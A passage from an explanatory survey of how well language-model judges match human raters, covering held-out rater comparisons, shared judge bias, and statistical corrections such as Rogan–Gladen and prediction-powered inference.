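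If only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's full spread of answers with the raters', not just the majority labels. This comparison worked nearly as well as response sets when few raters had a second option in mind. But it can't catch every problem. It would miss the one with judge B, which matched the people's percentages exactly.

How much response sets would help on a real task depends on why raters disagree. In *Activating the Annotator*, only one explanation in six named more than one reading. People may accept readings they don't mention, but if most raters have a single answer in mind, letting them tick several boxes will change little. The disagreement would then be between people, and the evaluator would do better to spend money on recruiting the right mix of raters.

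## Language models as judges: does agreement show that they are right?

Recruiting enough suitable raters is slow and expensive, so evaluators often have a language model rate the outputs instead. They usually check this judge by collecting human ratings for a few hundred outputs and calculating how well its scores match them. If the correlation or kappa is high, they use the judge for all other outputs.

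In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three language models rated the same 200 AI responses. The people's median rating correlated at 0.85 with the models' median rating, while pairs of individual people correlated at only 0.77 on average. Pooling ratings into a median raises the correlation by itself, so the higher figure doesn't show that the models agree with people better than people agree with each other.

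### What the usual check assumes

Chehbouni and colleagues point out that this check relies on convergent validity, with human ratings as the measure to match. They reviewed commonly cited papers on automated judges, and identified and questioned four assumptions behind the judges' use.

- Judges can stand in for people. This requires human ratings that are themselves good measurements, but many studies of generated text give raters vague instructions or leave the criteria undefined.
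- Judges are capable evaluators. In some experiments, models applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, or mixed up criteria such as fluency and relevance.
- Judging can scale. Developers now use language models to produce training data as well as to grade the results, and a judge may favour a model that learned from its own outputs or those of a closely related model.
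- Judging is cheap. The price of a model call leaves out other costs, such as energy use and lost work for human annotators.

A high correlation with human ratings mainly supports the claim that a judge can stand in for human raters on similar items. Even that support is weak if the judge and the raters had different instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues found this problem with SummEval, a set of news summaries that researchers often use to validate judges, when they compared its original instructions for rating fluency with those in three later papers on automated judges.

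| Who rated | Definition of fluency | Scale | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Quality of individual sentences | 1–5 | Five summaries side by side |
| Judge in one paper | A new definition that includes spelling and word choice | 1–3 | One summary at a time |
| Judge in another paper | The original definition, with "disfluency" as the lowest grade | 1–5 and 1–100 | One summary at a time |
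| Judge in another paper | None | A choice between two, or 1–10 | In pairs or one at a time |

Changes like these should make it harder for a judge to match the human ratings, but a high correlation in spite of them doesn't by itself show that the judge is rating fluency. Bad summaries are often bad in several ways at once, so the scores of a judge that ignored the definition and rated overall quality could still correlate well with human ratings of fluency. An evaluator can test for this by checking whether the judge's fluency scores correlate more strongly with human ratings of fluency than with human ratings of relevance.

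A single correlation can also hide poor performance on part of the data. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), three LLM judges scored whether two database entries described the same thing. Their scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 to 0.92 overall, but when the prompt revealed the correct label, the correlation among true matches was only 0.23 to 0.41. The high overall correlation is probably due largely to the difference between matches and non-matches, which such a prompt reveals.

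### Comparing a judge with a person on equal terms

An average of several people's ratings is more reliable than one person's, so it is easier to agree with. If a judge's correlation with one rater is r_JH, and two raters correlate with each other at r_HH, the judge's correlation with the average of k raters is roughly

r_JH × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r_HH))

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five judges and three people rate whether answers in Indian languages met the requirements of a task. The judges correlated with single human raters at 0.418, which is 12% below the 0.474 correlation between pairs of human raters. They correlated with the average of all three people at 0.519, as the formula predicts. An evaluator who compares 0.519 with 0.474 will wrongly conclude that the judges beat people.

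*Framing the Narrative* pooled the judges as well as the people. By the same formula, its figures imply a correlation of about 0.73 between one judge and one person, slightly below the 0.77 between two people. That is still a good result for the judges, but it doesn't show that they are better than a human rater.

A fairer method is to hold out one annotator, average the others, and compare both the judge and the held-out annotator with that average. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) builds a statistical test on this idea. The test holds out each annotator in turn and checks whether the judge matches the remaining annotators about as well as the held-out annotator does, with an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge passes if it succeeds for at least half of the annotators.

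He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, used held-out raters to re-examine three studies of judges in software engineering. They took the judge each study had reported as best and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement. The table shows four of their nine comparisons. A commit message is the note a programmer attaches to a change in the code.

| What people and judges rated | Raters per item | Raters with one another | Judge with pooled rating | Held-out rater with pooled rating |
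|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of code | 9 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| How well a commit message explains why the code changed | 6 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| How well a commit message describes what changed | 6 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Content of summaries of Python code | 3 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The judge scores higher than the people on readability and on explaining why, but not when a held-out rater is scored against the same kind of target as the judge. The judge scored below the held-out rater in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.30. The readability study had only 124 code snippets, so its gap of 0.12 could be due to chance.

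Newer models didn't consistently do better. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the originally reported judge in at most four of the nine comparisons. On readability they scored 0.17 to 0.19, while the older judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.28. CodeVisionary, a method in which several AI agents negotiate a score, reached 0.52 on the same task and was significantly ahead of the held-out rater in a stricter version of the comparison.

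#### Why judges look good on disputed items

Model judges often seem to outperform people on the items that people dispute most. He and colleagues found an especially large lead for GPT-4-turbo in rating the content of code summaries. When all three human raters gave different scores, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their median was 0.43 higher than the held-out raters' agreement with the others.

The selection of items can produce such a lead. If an evaluator picks items because the raters disagreed on them, the raters' agreement on those items will be low by construction. The judge's scores played no part in the selection, so they aren't affected in the same way.

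He and colleagues tested this by putting a person in the judge's place and using the other two raters' disagreement to select the items. The person led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on summaries of Python code, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same items. GPT-4-turbo's apparent superiority is therefore no evidence that it judges difficult cases better than people do.

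He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, that gives disputed items less weight. It is 0 for a scorer that picks ratings at random and 1 for a typical human rater. Suppose three people rate three items on a scale from 1 to 5, and random scores are spread evenly over the scale.

| Human ratings | Average distance between people | Average distance of a random score | Weight of the item | Judge's score | Judge's average distance |
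|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Any | No effect |

An item's weight is how much closer people's scores are to one another than a random score is to them. The judge's weighted improvement on random scoring is 2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1 = 2.67. People's improvement is 2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67 = 4.44, so the judge scores 2.67 / 4.44 = 0.60. This score is convenient for ranking many judges, but it leaves out how a judge behaves on the most disputed items, which may be the ones an evaluator cares about, for example when moderating borderline comments.

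### Judges that agree with one another

Judges can agree because they make the same mistake, yet evaluators with few human ratings often run several judges and treat agreement between them as a sign of quality. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a HealthBench criterion that a reply meets only if it asks no follow-up questions. When they tested it on a reply that consisted entirely of follow-up questions, judges from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, both marked the criterion as met. Haiku's written explanation correctly stated that the reply should fail.

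A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence that it is right. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, older models score 300 replies three times each. The models gave identical scores all three times for 97% and 92% of the replies, but their scores correlated with the average human rating at only 0.28 and 0.34. The nine human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.97, so noise in the human ratings can't explain the low correlations.

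Mukherjee and colleagues compared agreement between judges with agreement between people on a larger scale. Their main dataset has 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five language models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) rated every answer on three rubrics. The first, task quality, has requirements that a rater can verify. The second is whether the language sounds natural to a native speaker, and the third is whether the answer contains hallucinations, meaning unsupported content. Mukherjee and colleagues class these two as subjective. All the correlations in the table are between individual raters or judges.

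| Rubric | Judges with one another | People with one another | Judges with people | Judge–human as a share of human–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Natural language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less than people agreed among themselves. Someone who saw only the judges' scores would have no reason to suspect a problem.

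Random noise in individual ratings affects every figure in the table. The attenuation formula, which corrects a correlation for unreliable scores, gives a rough estimate of how closely the judges' shared view matches the people's. The estimated correlation is 0.83 for task quality, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.58 for natural language. The judges and the people therefore had a fair amount in common even on the subjective rubrics, but a large part of the judges' shared view differed from the people's.

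#### What the angles mean

Mukherjee and colleagues express these results as angles. If each rater's scores are pictured as an arrow, the angle between two arrows is 0° when the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 90° when they are unrelated. The cosine of the angle is the size of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 60°.

On task quality, the judges' scores were at an angle of 60.7° to the average of two raters, and a held-out person's scores were at 56.4°, a difference of 4.3°. The difference was 11.0° on natural language and 9.3° on hallucinations. For a single rubric, an angle contains the same information as a correlation, so these figures aren't additional evidence. However, angles help show what happens when an evaluator averages several judges. The judges' random differences cancel, and the average turns towards the direction they share. If people's scores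 point in a different direction, adding more judges of the same kind can't remove the remaining gap.

On task quality, the average of two judges was already closer to the reference than a held-out person was. On the subjective rubrics, even the average of five judges was farther from the reference than a held-out person was, at 67.6° versus 64.4° on natural language and 65.5° versus 63.8° on hallucinations.

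Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of similar judges would reach the level of one person on these two rubrics. This conclusion is doubtful because they assume that each extra judge helps only about 0.6 times as much as the one before. The usual formula for averages, under which the gains shrink more slowly, fits their hallucination results for one to five judges to within half a degree and predicts that eight to ten judges would match one person.

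But matching one person is a low standard for ten judges. By the same formula, a very large panel of judges would level off at about 61° on hallucinations, and a very large panel of people at about 43°. So the evidence for a shared bias is good, even if the claim about ensembles is too strong.

#### Whether the people are right

A language model judge can disagree with people and still be right. Three raters without financial training could all miss a false claim about tax law, and a model that spots it will agree with them less. The low agreement on how natural the language sounds is better evidence against the judges, because native speakers' reactions largely determine what sounds natural.

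The study also includes a health benchmark in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, where the gap looks worse. When 14 judges chose between pairs of answers, their average kappa was 0.445 with one another and 0.128 with people. Some of the gap may come from noisy human ratings, but the published data don't identify individual raters, so nobody can calculate how well the people agreed among themselves. In the examples that Mukherjee and colleagues discuss, judges favored medically complete answers, while people also considered whether a patient could afford the treatment and whether the answer was reassuring.

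Training three open models on human ratings made their scores more varied, but the models didn't agree much better with people about which answers were good. Before training, their scores spread over about a third of the range that people used. Training raised this to roughly the full range, but the angle between the models' scores and the human ratings stayed at 87–88°.

The contrast between checkable and subjective rubrics is plausible but rests on one checkable rubric and five judges. The results also varied by language. Averaged over the rubrics, the judges' correlation with one another exceeded their correlation with people by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu.

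### Rewriting a rubric until the judges agree

If judges disagree because a criterion is ambiguous, clarifying it might make them more accurate as well as more consistent. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They recorded their hypotheses and statistical tests in a time-stamped file, not an external registry, before the evaluation began.

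The procedure had three steps:

1. A language model split the rubrics of three datasets into 75 separate criteria.
2. The five judges applied the criteria to a small development sample, and a program selected 23 criteria on which they often disagreed.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote those 23, using the judges' explanations and, where possible, examples that all the judges had passed or failed.

This process used no human ratings. The judges then scored new items with the original and rewritten rubrics. As a control, they also used a version in which Claude had rewritten 23 other criteria. The table shows how the targeted rewriting changed the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

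| Dataset | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval, news summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench, health conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR, chatbot conversations | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Only the rise in alpha on SummEval met the conditions Han and Kim had set in advance. The fall on HealthBench and the rise on USR were not significant after correcting for nine tests. On SummEval, rewriting the control criteria left alpha almost unchanged, so it mattered which criteria were rewritten. But the control version agreed slightly better with people than the targeted version did on all three datasets, though these differences may be due to chance.

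A likely explanation is that the rewriting model had evidence that the judges interpreted a criterion in two ways, but no information about which interpretation the human raters had used. Suppose "relevant" could mean "covers the main event" or "leaves out minor details". Choosing one meaning will make the judges agree more with each other, but it will bring them closer to the human raters only if the raters used that meaning.

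However, the experiment was unlikely to detect a modest benefit, because Han and Kim compared people's ratings with the average of all five judges, and averaging had already removed most of the judges' random error. The reliability of that average on SummEval, estimated with the Spearman–Brown formula, was about 0.87 before the rewriting and 0.90 after it. If the rewriting had only removed noise, the correlation with experts would have risen from 0.501 to about 0.51, well within the confidence interval. An evaluator who uses a single judge would gain more, with the correlation rising by around 6%.

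The result rules out a large improvement for the five-judge average on SummEval, but the null results on the other datasets are less informative. On HealthBench, the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the test items, and none came with examples. The rewriting model also belongs to the same family as three of the five judges, which may have made its wording especially clear to those three.

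Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find ambiguous criteria, then consulting human ratings or the original instructions to decide what each criterion should mean. That seems right, since judges' scores can show that a criterion has two readings but not which one the evaluator intended.

### Where judges come close to people

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) argues that well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other, even in subjective domains. Its evidence includes a 2023 study in which GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus about chatbot replies more often than individual people did. This can happen if a judge shares the majority's taste and applies it more consistently than a typical rater.

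*AltRA-Test* (2026) replaces one person's rating with a language model's and checks whether agreement within the panel holds up. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35.3%). Passing means less when the people on the panel hardly agree with each other, as is often the case for irony or persuasiveness, because replacing one discordant rating with another leaves agreement much the same.

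Judges have done well when the question was narrow and they were given the evidence needed to answer it. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a judge decided whether a reply showed one named kind of undesirable behaviour. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and individual people and 0.76 between pairs of people. These figures can be compared fairly because neither uses pooled labels. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), two judges passed Calderon and colleagues' test when judging whether a description of part of a neural network was complete and which of two descriptions was better. Each test used only 50 items and three graduate students.

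In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a main judge that checked proposed scientific formulas against a fixed rubric based on published papers and could run code to test the formulas. They report kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 between their judges and experts, which is within the range for pairs of experts. But the judges were compared with the majority label of five experts, which is easier to match than one expert's label, so the comparison favors the judges.

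The judges in these studies mostly had to recognise or test a specific feature, which is often easier than rating how well somebody did something. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked for both kinds of judgement about AI-written analyses of human rights cases. Three judges matched law students' labels 96–98% of the time on whether a required step of the argument was present. For ratings of how thorough the steps were, the highest rank correlation between a judge and the students was 0.33.

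The students marked about 98% of the steps as present, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have done about as well as the models' 96–98%. The study is therefore better evidence that judging legal quality is hard for these models than that they can reliably spot a missing step.

A judge that agrees with an expert about as well as a second expert does can still make different kinds of error. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used four categories to label what a model did with a claim after a user challenged it. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert and 0.54 between two experts. But on replies where both experts chose the same label, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time, so many of its errors were on cases that people found clear. Merging the four categories into two, for whether the model kept or dropped its claim, raised the figure to 85.2%.

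An evaluator can get some warning that a judge's scores will differ from people's by first checking how much people disagree with one another. Mukherjee and colleagues divided their main dataset into nine combinations of rubric and subject. The judges' scores were generally further from people's where people agreed less, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between human agreement and the angle. Nine combinations are too few for a precise rule, and most of the pattern comes from the difference between task quality and the two subjective rubrics. But if a pilot study finds that people disagree widely on a criterion, the evaluator should plan for more human ratings before trusting a judge with it.

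## Correcting scores when the judge or the reference is wrong

Evaluators can use human ratings both to decide whether a judge is good enough to use and to measure how often it errs in each direction. They can then correct the judge's scores using those error rates.

### How a judge's errors distort a score

Suppose a judge marks each of a model's answers as correct or incorrect. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of truly correct answers that it marks as correct. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of truly incorrect answers that it marks as incorrect. If θ now stands for the model's true accuracy, the judge rightly passes a share θq₁ of all the answers and wrongly passes a share (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). The expected raw score is the sum of the two:

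p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. A model with a true accuracy of 50% therefore appears to score 60%, with 45 points from correct answers and 15 from incorrect ones. A model with a true accuracy of 80% appears to score 78%, with 72 points from correct answers and 6 from incorrect ones. The 30-point gap between the models shrinks to 18 points. The judge's errors cancel out only for a model with a true accuracy of 75%.

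Solving the equation for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the stronger model, this is (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.80. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) credits the formula to Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Here the judge is the test, and the share of correct answers replaces the share of people with the disease.

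The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes incorrect answers as often as correct ones, in which case the judge's scores can't be used to estimate accuracy.

If the judge has the same error rates for every model and J is positive, the raw scores still rank the models correctly on average. The ranking can reverse if the error rates differ between models, for example because one model's wrong answers are more convincing.

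| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Points from correct answers | 63 | 58.5 |
| Points from incorrect answers | 6 | 14 |
| **Raw score** | 69% | 72.5% |

### What the correction costs in human labels

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that both people and the judge have marked. These estimates are uncertain, and the error bar on the corrected score has to include that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use this approximation:

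variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge has marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set. Judging more answers shrinks only the term with n. A weak judge makes the denominator small, which magnifies all three terms.

Suppose the judge passes 600 of 1,000 answers. People label another 200 answers from the same model and find 100 correct and 100 incorrect. The judge passes 90 of the correct answers and fails 70 of the incorrect ones. The corrected accuracy is 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 60%. Even with unlimited judged answers, the interval would only narrow to about 41% to 59%. An interval that ignores the judge's errors would run from 57% to 63% and exclude the corrected estimate.

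In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues found that the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except near the accuracy where the judge's errors cancel out.

They also report that about 200 labels can be enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. Their example has a raw score of 30%, which implies a true accuracy of about zero, so the interval is cut off at zero. For a raw score of 60%, the formula above requires about 640 labels.

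An evaluator with 200 human labels could instead ignore the judge and report the share of answers that people marked as correct. In the example, this gives an interval of 43% to 57%, which is narrower than the corrected interval. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards their direct evidence of the model's accuracy.

Lee and colleagues' results imply that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected score can be more precise than human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges.

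In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to the exam questions in MMLU-Pro. Calibrating the judge would have taken fewer human labels than scoring answers directly in only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, it would not have saved labels in any pair. These comparisons leave out the work of finding enough incorrect answers for calibration, so the real savings would be smaller.

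A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but the judge-based method needed four times as many human labels as direct scoring. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would be nearly as accurate.

### Prediction-powered inference

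Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same labels. It measures how far the judge's score is above or below the human score on the human-labelled answers, and subtracts that difference from the judge's score on the rest. In the example, the judge passes 120 of the 200 labelled answers and people pass 100, so the judge's score is 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from its raw score of 60% gives 50%.

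The calculation can also start from the human labels:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

The difference in brackets indicates whether the labelled sample happened to contain better or worse answers than the rest. If the judge had passed only 57% of the 1,000 unlabelled answers, that would suggest the labelled ones were slightly better than average, and the estimate should fall below 50%. PPI sets λ to 1, which would lower the estimate by 3 points. PPI++, a refinement, chooses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. If the judge is useless, that λ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the human pass rate.

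The table applies the methods to the original example, using variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 60% | ±3.0 points, around the wrong value |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 50% | ±10.3 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| PPI | 50% | ±6.8 points |
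| PPI++ | 50% | ±5.7 points |

With PPI++, the 200 human labels are as informative as about 290 would be without the judge. This matches a rule of thumb in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) that a judge whose squared correlation with human scores is 0.4 makes each human label as informative as about 1.5 labels. Arawjo advises against using a judge when the squared correlation is below 0.2 or when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

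Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, PPI is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method beats PPI++ when the marks are either right or wrong. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. For some pairs, 90% intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were nearly useless, at 76 to 96 points wide.

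But the judges don't seem to have helped much even with PPI++. A 10% sample is 41 to 49 votes per pair, and those votes alone would give intervals 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula for a percentage. Both judges were poor, with a J as low as 0.14, so their verdicts could add little information.

Another option is to accept a small bias in exchange for less random error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Fitting the statistical model separately at different levels of the judge's confidence raised the improvement to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The paper's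 theory suggests that with enough labels the bias would outweigh the reduction in random error, at least if the limits on the error rates stay fixed.

#### When the labelled answers are not typical

PPI needs human labels for a random sample of the answers being scored. Suppose the labels instead come from an older, easier test on which the model's accuracy was 75%. The example judge's errors cancel out at that accuracy, so PPI estimates that no correction is needed. If the model's true accuracy on the new test is 50%, the judge will pass 60% of the answers, and PPI will leave that score unchanged, while the Rogan–Gladen formula will still give 50%.

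Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it allows the share of correct answers to change between the calibration set and the new test, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. That would let an evaluator calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for many models. However, a judge's error rates often change from one model to another.

### Comparing two models

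Correction can widen a false lead, as it does for models A and B from the earlier table. Suppose the evaluator calibrates the judge once, on a mix of answers from both models, and gets a specificity of 0.7. The corrected scores are 65% for A and 70.8% for B. Dividing by J magnifies the error, so B's false lead grows from 3.5 points to 5.8.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this effect in real data. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, but both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53).

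| Estimate of Gemma's lead (true value: +4.8 points) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared calibration's 95% intervals lay entirely below zero, so its results were confident but in the wrong direction. Separate Rogan–Gladen calibrations gave intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ estimated the correct direction but overstated the lead, and doubling the number of labels hardly changed its estimates.

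Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. A large difference is a reason not to use one calibration for both models, but a shared calibration can mislead even when the difference is small. On the mathematics questions, Gemma's true lead was only 0.3 points and the values of J were not clearly different, yet Qwen appeared significantly ahead under the shared calibration. The PPI++ intervals included the true difference.

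Significance tests on a judge's raw scores can give too many false positives even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, false positives were most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because such a judge has little random error, so even a slight bias towards one model looks statistically significant. PPI versions of nine standard tests kept false positives near the intended rate, as long as the items people labelled were chosen at random.

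#### Agents and long tasks

A judge's error rates may differ between models because the models produce different kinds of output. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web agents in which judges recognised 84–88% of successes on the shortest third of tasks but only 18–48% on the longest. An agent that succeeds by working slowly would therefore score too low, even though the judge isn't told which agent it is marking.

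In a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, applying the same correction to every agent produced errors of up to 24.5 points and never recovered the true ranking in 250 attempts. When people labelled a random sample of each agent's work, a method closely related to prediction-powered inference (PPI) kept the bias below 0.3 points.

If the calibration set contains no examples of some kind of output, the evaluator may only be able to report a range. In one example, 20% of an agent's work was of a kind missing from the calibration data, so the data were consistent with any success rate from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%, but applying the error rates from short tasks to the long ones gave 43.1%, below that range.

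Evaluators also need wider intervals if they check the results as labels come in and stop once a model seems ahead. Ameur and colleagues simulated this kind of checking by recalculating ordinary 95% intervals after every task, up to 3,000 tasks. The intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs, compared with 99.5% for intervals designed for repeated checking.

### When the human labels are wrong too

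All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 chatbot replies are unsafe and a perfect judge flags exactly those. The human raters also flag every unsafe reply, but they wrongly flag 10% of the 9,000 safe ones, so they label 1,900 replies unsafe. Measured against their labels, the judge appears to have found only 1,000 of 1,900 unsafe replies, a sensitivity of 53%.

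*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) found the same 53% in a simulation of a perfect diagnostic model. In the simulation, 10% of patients had the disease, and the reference labels wrongly marked 10% of healthy patients as having it. False positives in the reference distort the score more when the condition is rarer.

Correcting the chatbot judge's score would then make it worse. The judge reports the right figure, 10% unsafe, and both the Rogan–Gladen formula and PPI change it to 19%, the share the raters flag. More labels would only make the estimate of that 19% more precise. Choi and colleagues point out that calibrating a judge against imperfect labels measures its agreement with the annotator, not with the truth.

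If the evaluator knows the human raters' error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula can correct the rate of unsafe replies estimated from their labels. With a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.9 for unsafe replies, it corrects an observed rate of 19% to 10%. But someone has to measure those error rates against a better reference, such as a panel of experts who discuss each case. Without one, a single human label per reply isn't enough to recover the true rate.

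### Estimating accuracy without a trusted reference

When no better reference exists but several imperfect judges have marked the same answers, latent-class models can be used. These models treat the true label as unobserved and estimate the judges' error rates from their patterns of agreement.

The 1979 Dawid–Skene model can weight automated judges by their accuracy, as it does human raters. A typical procedure starts with the majority vote as a provisional answer key and uses it to estimate each judge's error rates and how common each label is. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the probable labels, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize.

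Estimating a model's accuracy from the judges' marks alone relies on conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, one judge's mistake on an answer makes another judge's mistake on it neither more nor less likely. Under this assumption, k judges leave 2k + 1 unknowns, because each judge has an unknown sensitivity and specificity and the model's accuracy is also unknown. The judges' marks can form 2ᵏ patterns, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data provide 2ᵏ − 1 independent figures. Two judges provide 3 figures for 5 unknowns, and three provide 7 for 7, so at least three judges are needed.

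| Judges | Unknowns | Figures from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Two judges aren't enough to determine the model's accuracy. Suppose that each passes 78% of the answers and both pass 66.6%. The model's accuracy could be 80%, if each judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The same results also fit an accuracy of 60%, if each judge has a sensitivity of 0.976 and a specificity of 0.514. A third judge of the same quality would distinguish these cases, because the share of answers passed by exactly one of the three judges would be 11.0% in the first case and 15.5% in the second.

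Having as many figures as unknowns doesn't guarantee a solution, but Ameur and colleagues give equations that show how to find one. For judges 1, 2 and 3,

c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃

Here c₁₂ is the covariance between the marks of judges 1 and 2, and T is the corresponding quantity for all three judges. The other two pairs have equations like the one for c₁₂. Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels every J:

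T² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)² / (θ(1 − θ))

For three judges with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and a model with 80% accuracy, this ratio is 2.25. An accuracy of 20% gives the same ratio, because swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" everywhere leaves the pattern of agreement unchanged. The evaluator rules out the 20% solution by assuming the judges are better than chance.

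#### Two judges and two sets of answers

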